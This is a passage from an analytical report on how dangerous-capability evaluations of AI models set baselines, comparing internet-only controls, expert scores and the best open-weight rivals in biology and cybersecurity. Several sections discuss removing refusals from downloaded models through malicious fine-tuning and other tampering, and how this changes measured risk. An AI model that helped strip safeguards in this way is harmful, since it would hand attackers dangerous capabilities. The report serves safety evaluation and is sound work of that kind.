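Estimating how much an open-weight release would help a novice therefore requires borrowing a result from closed models. This is reasonable up to a point. If open-weight models trail the frontier by six to twelve months, as the estimates cited by Casper and colleagues suggest, then by the summer of 2026 anyone could download a model about as capable as those in the laboratory trial. But an attacker could also tune a downloaded model for the job and connect it to other tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for similar reasons, since their novices had four hours of training in using language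 models and the models had no extra tools built around them. On the other hand, a downloaded model may be harder to set up and use than a company's finished product, so a novice might get less from it.

### Search engines that now answer with AI

"Internet access" sounds like a fixed condition. In practice each research team built its own version:

| Trial | Time per person | What the control group could not use |
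|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Up to 80 hours over seven weeks | The language models under test. No team, with or without a model, could use print, the dark web or sources in other languages |
| OpenAI | One session of up to 5 hours | Any generative AI, including AI features in search engines |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | Language models and Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above the search results |
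| Hong and colleagues | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | All known tools based on language models, including AI summaries in search, as well as email, chat and posting on forums |

In the trials from OpenAI, Zhang and Hong, the control group used the internet with AI removed. Few people now search without AI unless they deliberately avoid it. Suppose that in a trial, 10% of people succeed with AI-free search, 14% with an ordinary search engine that shows AI answers, and 20% with a dedicated model. The model's uplift is 10 percentage points against AI-free search and 6 against ordinary search.

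Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A researcher who wants to know how much AI has added in total should remove the AI answers from the search results, because they are part of what AI has added. A researcher who wants to know what a person gains today by opening a dedicated model should leave them in. The control group's performance then depends on which search engine people used, in which month, and how readily its AI discussed the subject, so the result goes out of date whenever the search company changes its product. If a trial reports only "internet access", readers can't tell which uplift it measured.

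Removing AI completely from a control group's internet access is probably no longer possible. A firewall can block chatbots and AI summaries in search results, but it lets through ordinary web pages written with a chatbot. The control group may therefore do slightly better than it would have before language models existed, in which case the trial will slightly understate the total effect of AI.

Restrictions unrelated to AI have the opposite effect. Hong and colleagues let their control group read forums but not ask questions on them, to prevent live help from outside. Real novices can ask strangers, so some of the benefit attributed to the model in a trial may come from being able to ask anyone at all.

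### Control groups that use AI anyway

Participants may use a chatbot in secret. Suppose that a model raises the success rate of everyone who uses it by d, that a share u of the treatment group really uses it, and that a share c of the control group uses one too. The trial will measure

measured uplift = (u − c) × d

If the true effect is 20 points, and nine in ten of the treatment group use the model while three in ten of the control group cheat by using it too, the measured uplift will be 12 points. Cheating makes AI look less useful than it is, so it is a reason to doubt a reassuring result but not an alarming one.

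Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that some people in their control group used models outside the study's platform. They argue that most of those taking the written tests had little reason to cheat, because they were on-site staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers. If some did cheat, the true uplift was larger than reported.

Whether the control group used AI matters more for the laboratory trial, because its main result showed no uplift. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laptops and the network, and afterwards asked participants what they had used. Four of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. Even if those four had used it all the time, the measured effect would have been only about a twentieth smaller than the true one, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion. People may under-report cheating,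 but most of the control group would have had to cheat to hide a doubling of the success rate.

Some people in the treatment group barely use the model. OpenAI found that a small but noticeable fraction never used GPT-4, and in the laboratory trial usage ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. OpenAI let participants choose whether to use the model because real attackers may also wrongly dismiss it. That is reasonable for estimating the effect of making a model available to everyone. But a developer estimating the worst case needs to know what an attacker could do by using the model constantly and well, and including people who ignored it in the average makes that estimate too low.

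If the test is online, the control group can also cheat using only a search engine, which raises its score and again makes the model appear to add less. A few of Zhang's participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and another public test posted in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other test.

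### Time, skill and the right document

A baseline can be too weak as well as contaminated. In OpenAI's five-hour sessions, people took 20 to 30 minutes per task and almost everyone finished, whereas an attacker could spend months. OpenAI lists the time limit as a weakness, and it is unclear whether the group with AI or the group without it would have gained more from extra time.

The two 2026 trials suggest different effects of trial length on measured uplift. In the computer trial, the control group's scores barely moved over time while the treatment group's rose on most tests, so a shorter trial would have understated the uplift. In the laboratory trial, the control group took six days longer to succeed at cell culture, but many of its members eventually did, so Hong and colleagues might have reported a larger gap if they had stopped early.

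One of Zhang's tasks shows how much results depend on the resources the control group has. For a long virology design problem, the researchers gave every participant the published paper that documented the method. The control group scored 58% and the treatment group 53%, making this the only one of the eight tests on which models did not help. The researchers suspect that with the paper provided, participants only had to read it instead of doing a hard search. They also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, much of the uplift on the other tests came from finding the right source, and a control group with skilled help finding sources would have closed part of the gap.

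Experts are poor judges of how well the control group will do. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would finish the core sequence with the internet alone and 27% with models, and both figures were much too high. But more than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture, which many consider hard to learn without a mentor. OpenAI was also surprised by how easily its participants found detailed information online. An assessor who estimates the internet baseline from expert opinion instead of running a control group could set it too high or too low.

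People's skill in searching may also change. Around half of the students in OpenAI's study already used language models every day outside it. As that habit spreads, researchers who ban chatbots will increasingly be testing people without their usual tool. These people may search worse than those who never had it, and the measured uplift would then include the effect of taking the tool away.

### A baseline frozen at an earlier year

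An assessor may prefer a fixed baseline, and some safety frameworks name a past year for this purpose. Progress in AI cannot raise such a baseline, because the comparison remains with what people could do before newer models were released.

Nobody can run a trial on the internet of 2021, so the assessor has to approximate it. The assessor can block AI on today's internet, as the recent trials did, but today's web contains newer tutorials, videos and papers, and participants may have already learned biology from a chatbot. The assessor can instead reuse an old control group's results, but only if the tasks and marking are the same and the participants are similar. Outsiders can't do this with OpenAI's trial because OpenAI keeps most of the tasks and the marking scheme secret for safety reasons.

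An old control group also doesn't reflect progress unrelated to language models. OpenAI points out that the spread of cloud labs, which carry out experiments remotely for customers, could change the risk considerably. Suppose that 6% of an old control group succeeded, that 9% would succeed today without a model because laboratory services have improved, and that 12% succeed today with a model. The model appears to add 6 percentage points over the old control group, but 3 of those points come from the improved laboratory services.

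### Total uplift and the effect of one more release

A comparison with AI-free search measures the combined contribution of all the models a person could have used, so it can't isolate what the tested model adds. Zhang's participants quadrupled their odds of a right answer using models that companies had already released, and 90% of them showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. If a developer now released an open-weight model of the same quality and ran the same trial, it would find the same large uplift over internet search, even though the release might give attackers almost nothing they lacked.

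A small uplift over the internet is more informative than a large one. If a new model barely helps people who have only a search engine, it should help people who already have a good model even less, as long as existing models don't leave people worse off than search does. Total uplift is then an upper limit on what the release adds, but an imprecise trial can't establish a low limit. For example, the interval that Hong and colleagues report for the core sequence is wide enough to include 17% of novices finishing with models, against 6.6% without.

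To measure what one release adds, researchers would need a third group with the internet and the best existing open-weight model. Suppose 6% of people succeed with the internet alone, 14% with the existing model and 15% with the new one. By the same formula that gives the number of test items, they would need about 220 people per group to show that the existing model beats the internet alone, and more than 19,000 per group to show that the new model beats the existing one. Trials with people can detect the total effect of AI on novices, but assessors have to rely on tests of the models themselves to detect differences between similar ones.

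## Human experts as the baseline

Scores from professional laboratory workers who take the same test as a model give the reader a scale for judging the model's score. Wallace and colleagues report expert scores for this reason wherever they have them.

An expert baseline supports a different claim from an internet baseline. Attackers already have internet search, but almost none have a cooperative virologist, so a model that does as well as experts might fill that role. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the world has been fairly safe because only a few hundred people have trained in the top virology programmes, and none of them has been inclined to start a pandemic. It argues that the risk rises by orders of magnitude if hundreds of millions of people can get the same skills from a chatbot. This argument depends on the test score being a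 good measure of the skill.

### Why expert-level scores do not settle the question of danger

A model can match experts on a proxy test without being dangerous. Experts averaged about 22% on the best-known virology test, although they can evidently do virology. The test leaves out much of what makes them competent, so a model that scores 50% is not twice as competent as they are. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found at most a modest benefit from models with high test scores.

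Test scores sometimes carry over to the laboratory. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA with a commercial kit. All three attempts worked, and the model did better with the real robot than in simulation, probably because a person kept passing the error messages back to it until the program ran. However, the robot did the handwork that novices have to learn.

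A model can increase risk without matching experts. Suppose that on some test a novice scores 10%, a model 35% and an expert 55%. A novice who copies the model's answers would more than triple their score. An attacker who already has some training may need help with only one unfamiliar technique, and an average over a hundred questions doesn't show whether the model can provide that help. Commentators in AI Frontiers add that companies have begun setting thresholds so high that real virologists, who have the skills to cause great harm, might count as "not concerning enough".

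### The expert baselines in the gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues ran four main biology tests and drew an expert line on each. The lines are different statistics:

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Experts | Tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Find the error in a published laboratory protocol | 54%, the 80th percentile | 19 PhD scientists | Below |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people in the field seldom write down | 80%, for the experts' most common answer | PhDs, number not given | Probably above |
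| Gryphon free response | Long written answers about biological threats | Roughly 20% | Not described | Above |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished protocol | The 80th percentile | 12 PhD scientists | Below |

On ProtocolQA, 80% of the scientists scored no higher than about 54%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a median of 42%, so a model that scored 48% would beat the median scientist but fall short of the 54% baseline. The model card calls the 54% a "consensus" score, but the paper's description of it as an 80th percentile is more plausible because free-text answers have no obvious consensus. AI Frontiers' commentators give a human average of 79% for the original multiple-choice version, so the question format can matter as much as the choice of experts.

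OpenAI based its tacit-knowledge baseline on the answer that experts chose most often for each question, not on any individual expert's answers. Those answers were right 80% of the time. A group's most common answer is usually more accurate than its members' individual answers. For example, suppose five experts each have a 57% chance of picking the right one of four options, choose independently, and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. With ties broken at random, their most common answer will be right about 77% of the time.

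The 57% in this example is the median expert's score on a multiple-choice test with the same 80% consensus baseline, according to a third-party copy of OpenAI's system card for o1, an earlier model. Every model in that comparison beat the median expert and none beat the consensus, so OpenAI could accurately have described the results as either above or below expert level.

Wallace and colleagues give only an approximate Gryphon baseline and do not explain how they obtained it. It could be low because the questions are hard, or because experts wrote short answers and lost marks on a detailed scoring guide, as may have happened in OpenAI's 2024 trial. A reader therefore can't tell how capable a model must be to exceed it.

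On TroubleshootingBench, the 80th percentile of the 12 scientists' scores is close to the third-best score. If the 12 are a random sample of similar scientists, the range from the sixth-best score to the best has about a 91% chance of containing the true 80th percentile. That range covers half the group's scores, so testing a different 12 scientists could have changed the baseline considerably.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss clearly passed the Gryphon line once it stopped refusing. It probably passed the tacit-knowledge line too, since it scored a point above o3, which had passed. It fell short on both tests of finding errors in protocols. The ProtocolQA result is decent evidence that the model lacked a skill that experts have. Neither the strictness of the 80th percentile nor a lack of effort explains the result, because OpenAI's model card reports that every model also scored below the median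 expert, and the team had added training data for this skill after early experiments showed it was the model's largest gap. The result does not show how much a novice could do without that skill.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. They wrote its 322 questions with 57 virologists, many of whom drew on problems in their own experiments, and tried to make the answers hard to find online. The questions cover practical laboratory work and leave out openly hazardous material. Many include images.

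Each expert answered questions in their own sub-field that they had not written or reviewed. According to the forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, the experts averaged 22.1% with internet access, while o3 scored 43.8%. SecureBio also compared each model with each expert on the questions that expert was given. AI Frontiers' commentators report that GPT-4o outperformed 53% of the experts, o1 89% and o3 95%, while the forum post gives 94% for o3.

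All-or-nothing scoring widens the gap between experts and models. Each question in the current version lists four to ten statements, and a person or model gets the mark only by selecting every correct statement and no wrong one. If every question had five statements and each judgement were independent, the experts' 22.1% would correspond to judging 74% of statements correctly, and the model's 43.8% to judging 85% correctly. The model's score is twice as high, but its advantage on each judgement is about 11 percentage points. Whether the gap in scores or the gap per judgement matters more depends on whether one wrong judgement would ruin the experiment.

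The newest results come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first open-weight model. Reflection AI ran Beam and 12 other open models three times on each of four SecureBio tests, without web access or other tools:

| Test | Questions | Expert score | Beam | Highest of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text-only questions | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
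| Human pathogens | 100 | About 31% (median) | 61% | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular biology | 200 | About 33% (median) | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Rare expert knowledge | 96 | About 14% (mean) | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

Two of these expert scores are medians and one is a mean. On the human pathogens test, all 13 models beat the expert score, including gpt-oss as OpenAI released it, without malicious fine-tuning. The lowest model score was 48.3%. Because every model beat the expert score, that score can't help an assessor decide whether one more release matters. Reflection AI itself cautions that the virology score does not measure success in the laboratory or improvement in a user's performance.

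*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 did about twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only questions. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 now scores 2.7 times the expert figure, although on a revised set of questions.

Closed models also outscore the experts. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full VCT, including the questions with images, and beat every expert who had taken the test. Beam's 52% is for the text-only questions, so the two models are not necessarily equal. On the test of rare knowledge, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. Tailored subsets are fair to specialists, but an individual's score on a short one is nearly meaningless.

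Wallace and colleagues ran gpt-oss on 101 text-only VCT questions, because it can't read images, but quoted the expert average of 22% from the full test. A later text-only expert average of 21.1% suggests that the mismatch made little difference. The choice of test can matter far more. OpenAI's model card used an older set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, on which the human average was 40%.

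### Cybersecurity tests without a measured baseline

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues had no human scores. They expected a professional to solve all five simulated networks and most of the capture-the-flag challenges. In a chart caption, they also mention a "50% professional human level" on the challenges, without explaining where the number comes from. Their only comparison model for these tests was o3.

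An expectation of how experts would perform can still support a reassuring conclusion when the models do very badly, as they did on the networks. It would be much less useful if a model had solved, say, 45% of the professional-level challenges, because an assessor would then need to know whether real professionals solve 50% or 90%, how long they take and how many attempts they make.

### What a rigorous human baseline requires

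Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines used in tests of AI models. They argue that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models, and they offer a checklist for designing and reporting baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), draws on this work. It asks developers to describe the experts, how they recruited them, the experts' time, resources and incentives, the spread of human scores, and any difference between the human test and the model's.

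OpenAI documents its experts' qualifications better than any other part of its baselines. For three of the four tests, the experts had PhDs and at least a year of laboratory work. But the 12 experts on TroubleshootingBench came from fields as different as virology and protein engineering, and Wallace and colleagues do not say whether each answered only questions near their own speciality. If a protein engineer had to debug a virologist's procedure, the baseline is lower than a specialist's would be. The VCT avoids this problem by matching questions to experts' sub-fields. Liu and colleagues wanted people who could both do molecular biology and write software, so they required at least a year of one and two years of the other, and checked résumés.

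The human samples are small. OpenAI had 19 scientists for one test and 12 for another, and did not report the number for the other two. Liu and colleagues had between 9 and 13 people on each of their three tasks, and their average scores ranged from 20% to 33%. All eight models they tested beat the median person on every task. With so few people, it is safer to claim that models beat the typical participant than to claim by how much.

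The studies differ more in the time and tools they gave experts. OpenAI's descriptions of its four biology baselines do not mention how long the experts had or whether they could use the internet. The fine-tuned gpt-oss had a web browser, so if the experts did not, the comparison favours the model. Liu and colleagues allowed up to five hours per task and banned AI, enforcing the ban with screenshots and by comparing submissions with answers from models. Their participants spent 175 hours on about 36 submissions, or close to five hours each, which suggests that many reached the limit and would have done better with more time.

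Liu and colleagues paid experts $200 for each finished task, or at least $40 an hour, which rewards finishing rather than being right. OpenAI's descriptions do not mention pay. Experts who are bored or rushed score lower, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly run human test produces an artificially low baseline. Liu and colleagues made allowances for people by correcting simple programming slips, such as wrong indentation, before marking and by leaving out two incomplete submissions. They also made an allowance for models by excluding refusals.

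A low human baseline makes a model look more capable, and a high one makes it look less capable. A company that wants to advertise a superhuman model therefore benefits from a weak human score, while a company that wants to show its model is safe to release benefits from a strong one. A careless human score of 20% on the Gryphon questions would have made gpt-oss look more alarming than it was, and an 80% consensus score on tacit knowledge would make most models look less alarming.

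McCaslin and colleagues ask developers without a human baseline to explain why one would not be feasible or appropriate, and to give another comparison point. Wallace and colleagues used o3 as the comparison point for cybersecurity, but did not explain why they had not tested any professionals.

### Which experts a model has to beat

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model "High" capability in biology if it gives novices enough help to create known biological threats. Expert baselines measure how well experts answer questions, so even if those scores were perfectly accurate, someone would have to decide which baselines a model must beat before OpenAI concludes that it could help a novice that much.

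In October 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described its review of OpenAI's gpt-oss fine-tuning study. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could recommend only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. Six of its 17 recommendations were urgent, including one that asked OpenAI to set clear criteria for rating a model High and to justify them.

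OpenAI had rated its closed model o3 below High even though o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of the company's four biology tests at the time, all but ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA therefore seemed especially important to the rating, so METR asked for further checks on it. An earlier version of the test turned out to have overstated the models' performance, and OpenAI fixed the test and ran all the models again.

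OpenAI did not publish the criteria. Wallace and colleagues wrote that OpenAI decides by a "holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits set before it saw the results. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it chose them, or how it had registered them. METR counted the recommendation as partially addressed. METR also disclosed that its discussion of these criteria had referred to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, and that OpenAI had asked it to remove the reference because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential.

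Secret thresholds are better than none, but outsiders can't check that OpenAI set them beforehand, and the choice of rule could change the rating. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below the expert baseline on two of the four main tests and apparently above it on the other two. It was therefore safely below High if OpenAI's rule requires a model to beat every baseline, but not if beating half is enough.

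A rule that requires a model to beat every baseline also makes it easy for a new test to change the outcome. OpenAI had a good reason to build TroubleshootingBench, because outside reviewers had asked for a protocol test whose answers were not online. But o3 falls short of the experts on it too, so adding the test gave o3 a second failure. METR acknowledges that new tests make it hard to keep thresholds fixed, and suggests that developers could update their thresholds regularly, as long as they show each update to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses it.

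## The best existing open-weight model as the baseline

A developer deciding whether to publish an open-weight model has to know what attackers can already download. If existing open models already beat the expert score on a test, comparing the new model with experts doesn't help with that decision. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI asked whether releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It concluded that the release would not, because on most of its tests at least one existing open model came close to matching gpt-oss-120b.

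This baseline matches the release decision more closely than the others do, because a developer can't take other companies' models off the internet and can only decide whether to add its own. Someone who downloads an existing open-weight model can run it offline, fine-tune it and ignore the terms of use, and could do the same with the new one, so the comparison keeps the attacker's freedom constant and changes mainly the model. Comparing with internet search changes whether the person has a model at all, and comparing with a closed model also changes the filters, the monitoring and the company's power to close accounts.

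Matching the best open model does not show that either model is safe, and the result applies only to the skills tested. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models only in biology. In cybersecurity, they compared it only with the closed model o3. Their conclusion that gpt-oss added minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models is therefore based only on the biology results.

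### What "best" means

The best model depends on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concludes in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI lists scores on eight tests for both GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 scored higher on six. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher on a test of rewriting software in another programming language (43.8 against 41.7) and on one mathematics contest (96.4 against 95.5). Chance could easily have produced the gap on seven of the eight tests. On the eighth, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, GLM-5.2 led by about 7 points, but CAISI had estimated DeepSeek's score from part of the set.

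Elicitation can reverse a ranking this close. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro on two of the three tests. It would have trailed on all three if its scores had fallen by that much and DeepSeek's had stayed the same.

The best model also depends on the field. Zhang (2026) reports in a master's thesis, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks, and that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released a month later, set the standard for searching and browsing the web. An attacker who needed to gather information would have chosen a different model from one who needed to solve a hard problem. Even within biology, three different models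 led on SecureBio's four tests in Reflection AI's results.

The best existing model for an attacker also depends on the size of model they can run. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with as little as 16. DigitalToday (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. At the same memory per parameter as gpt-oss-120b, it would need about 900 gigabytes, or at least 12 of those cards. A well-funded group can rent that hardware. A person with one good computer can't run the model at home and would have to go through a hosting company, which might notice what they were doing, so the best existing model for that person is the best small one.

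A small release that only matches the score of a much larger rival can therefore still add a good deal for attackers with modest hardware. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability comparisons on gpt-oss-120b, the more capable model. That covers the worst case for a rich attacker, but it doesn't show whether gpt-oss-20b was the strongest model for biology that would run on an ordinary computer. In a thesis, Zhang argues that assessors routinely leave their assumptions about attackers implicit, and proposes stating six attributes before testing, including money, technical skill and time. Stating these would also settle which models belong in the comparison.

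Even a single assessment also needs a cut-off date for choosing its baseline, because the leading model can change within months. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025. By May 2026 it described DeepSeek V4 Pro that way, and by July it considered GLM-5.2 the probable leader among open-weight models. A model's launch and the release of its weights can also fall on different dates. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British AI Security Institute and CAISI, came out on July 23 and used GLM-5.2 as the open-weight comparison, which was the right choice while nobody could download Kimi K3. An assessor who tested a different model in August should have used Kimi K3 as the baseline.

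### gpt-oss against three open-weight rivals

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI, and Qwen3 Thinking from Alibaba. They tuned only gpt-oss.

| Test | Open-weight rivals tested | Result for the tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | All three | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | All three | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon free response | All three | Within noise of all three |
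| TroubleshootingBench | All three | Significantly better, as was gpt-oss before tuning |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | DeepSeek R1-0528 only | About 3 to 5 points better than the rival with browsing |

The nearest rival changes from test to test, and on TroubleshootingBench, with its unpublished procedures, no rival was near.

Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking are missing from the SecureBio comparison because their developers released them after SecureBio had finished its analysis. Adding them could not have lowered the best competing score, so gpt-oss's lead over the best open-weight model available on release day was at most its lead over DeepSeek R1-0528, apart from noise. It may have been much smaller, since Kimi K2 had matched gpt-oss on tacit knowledge.

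The four tests have only a few hundred questions in all, so the average gap is noisy. If scores were around 40% and the pathogen test had 100 questions, as it did when Reflection AI used it, the margin of error on that gap would be about 7 points, or about 5 in a paired analysis. A different set of equally good questions could have turned a 3-point lead into a tie.

### Tuned or untuned: four possible comparisons

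An assessor can test each of the two models as released or after tuning, which allows four comparisons. In the earlier invented example, the new model scored 60 after tuning, while its open-weight rival scored 57 as released and 62 after the same tuning. Suppose also that the new model scored 48 as released.

| | Rival as released (57) | Rival after tuning (62) |
|---|---|---|
| **New model as released (48)** | −9. What the release adds for people who use models as they download them | −14. Whether the unmodified new model beats what a tuning attacker can already have |
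| **New model after tuning (60)** | +3. What the new weights and the tuning add together | −2. What the new weights add for an attacker who would tune whichever model they used |

The worst case for an open-weight release is a skilled attacker who fine-tunes the model. That attacker could have fine-tuned the best existing open-weight model instead, so comparing the two models after fine-tuning, with matched elicitation, measures the marginal risk from this attacker. Comparing the models as released suits an attacker who lacks the skill or patience to fine-tune, although that attacker may be able to download a version that someone else has tuned.

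Write T₀ and T₁ for the new model's score before and after tuning, and C₀ and C₁ for the rival's. The matched gap is

T₁ − C₁ = (T₀ − C₀) + (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

or the gap as released, plus what tuning adds to the new model, minus what it adds to the rival. In the example that is −9 + 12 − 5 = −2. If tuning helped both models equally, the gap as released would be the right answer and nobody would need to tune anything.

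Fine-tuning seldom helps two models equally. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, which found that removing harmful material from a model's training data was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. Two models with the same score as released could therefore score very differently after tuning, depending on what their developers had filtered out. The existing model that scores highest as released may not be the strongest after tuning, so tuning only that model can miss the strongest baseline.

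If tuning never lowers a score, the matched gap lies between two of the other gaps:

T₀ − C₁ ≤ T₁ − C₁ ≤ T₁ − C₀

In the example, −2 lies between −14 and +3. Tuning can damage a model's capabilities. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that methods of removing refusals differ in how well they preserve a model's answers to harmless questions. The inequality still holds if each score after tuning is that of the best version the attacker has, because an attacker can go back to the original model if tuning goes badly.

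A developer that tunes only its own model can calculate the upper limit on the gap, T₁ − C₀. If that limit is low, it is enough to support a reassuring claim. To support an alarming claim, the developer would need the lower limit, T₀ − C₁, or the matched gap itself, and both require tuning the rival model.

### Which way OpenAI's comparison leans

OpenAI set its tuned model against untuned rivals. The resulting gap overstates the matched gap by whatever tuning would have added to the rival:

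T₁ − C₀ = (T₁ − C₁) + (C₁ − C₀)

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that testing a model only with prompts gives a lower bound on its worst-case behavior. The score of an existing open-weight model that has not been fine-tuned is such a lower bound, so subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's score can overstate the gap between the two models.

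Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the comparison models' worst-case capabilities and lacked the capacity to tune them all. They also expected most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, so that a model which beat it would really be more capable.

Comparing a tuned model with untuned rivals inflates its lead, which strengthens a finding of a small gap. The tuned gpt-oss had the advantage of training and tools on the Gryphon questions and still only matched three untuned models, which would probably have been level or ahead with equal treatment. The same reasoning applies to the tie with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge. The bias also makes a statistical upper limit on the lead more trustworthy. Under the assumptions used above for the SecureBio tests, a paired analysis that found a 5-point lead could put the true lead below about 9 points with 95% confidence. The lead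 over an equally tuned rival would be lower still.

A large gap is weaker evidence when only the new model has been tuned, because the assessor can't tell how much of it comes from the new weights and how much from the tuning. If the tuned gpt-oss had led an untuned DeepSeek R1 by 20 points on the Gryphon questions, a critic could fairly say that tuning R1 might have raised its score by 20 points too. In that case, attackers would already have had the ability, and withholding gpt-oss would not have kept it from them.

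The lead on TroubleshootingBench is harder to attribute to tuning alone, since gpt-oss also led there before tuning. By the formula for the matched gap, the lead would remain unless tuning helped the rivals more than it helped gpt-oss. This is the study's best evidence that the release gave attackers something new, although finding a fault in a written procedure is only one of many skills.

One difference could instead make the new model seem to add less than it does. The original ProtocolQA questions are public, and a rival's developer may have trained on them, knowingly or not, which would raise the rival's score without improving its skill. OpenAI blocked its own models from looking up the source protocols during the test but couldn't control what other companies had trained on. CAISI (2026) found a similar pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model looked about two months behind the leading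 closed models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, and about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which includes unpublished tests.

### Cheaper ways to match

Wallace and colleagues tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial tool that searches the web and writes reports, as a stand-in for a fine-tuned rival model. Press coverage and posts by Perplexity's chief executive implied that it was DeepSeek R1 with added software or training for browsing. The tool gives some idea of how much browsing can help a rival model, but it's a poor substitute for one tuned maliciously. Perplexity built it for ordinary customers, so nobody had tried to make it better at dangerous biology. The researchers also had to infer which model it used, and Perplexity could change that model at any time.

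An assessor could match elicitation without repeating the whole study for every rival. Most of gpt-oss's gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and an assessor could do both for a rival without a long training run on biology. Wallace and colleagues already did this kind of matching with one of their own closed models, o4-mini. They gave it the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss, with the same mix of data, and compared the two to test whether filtering biology out of gpt-oss's training data had weakened it. Matching another company's model takes more engineering, because OpenAI built its training system around its own models, but an assessor could limit the work to the one or two strongest rivals.

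The assessor would also have to decide what counts as the same tuning. Identical data and an identical budget may suit one model better than another, just as one prompt can. Fine-tuning is also only one way to modify a downloaded model. Casper and colleagues also list steering, editing and pruning, and say that little infrastructure exists for testing any of them. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a shared toolkit of such attacks and tests to compare defences against tampering, because researchers had each tested their own defence in their own way, with inconclusive results. Comparing tuned models across companies is difficult for the same reason.

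### Comparison models that refuse

A model can fail a question about biological threats because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to answer. An attacker can remove the refusals from a downloaded model, so refusals by the existing model set the baseline too low and make the new release seem to add more capability than it does. If the new model refuses and the existing one doesn't, the new model looks safer than it is, as the released gpt-oss did on the Gryphon questions.

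Dombrowski and colleagues separate the two causes. They measure accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions, measure compliance as the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers, and multiply:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Suppose an existing model has 60% accuracy and answers 20% of harmful requests, and a new one has 55% accuracy and answers 90%. Multiplying accuracy by answer rate gives 12% for the existing model and about 50% for the new one, so the new model looks four times as dangerous. Once an attacker has removed the refusals from both, the existing model is slightly ahead. The product is only a rough measure, because a model may refuse most often on the subjects it knows best, but it shows how much of a gap comes from differences in refusal rates alone.

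The researchers tested open-weight models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. The difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grew with size. The largest models are usually the candidates for "best existing open-weight model", so refusals distort the baseline most for the models an assessor is most likely to choose.

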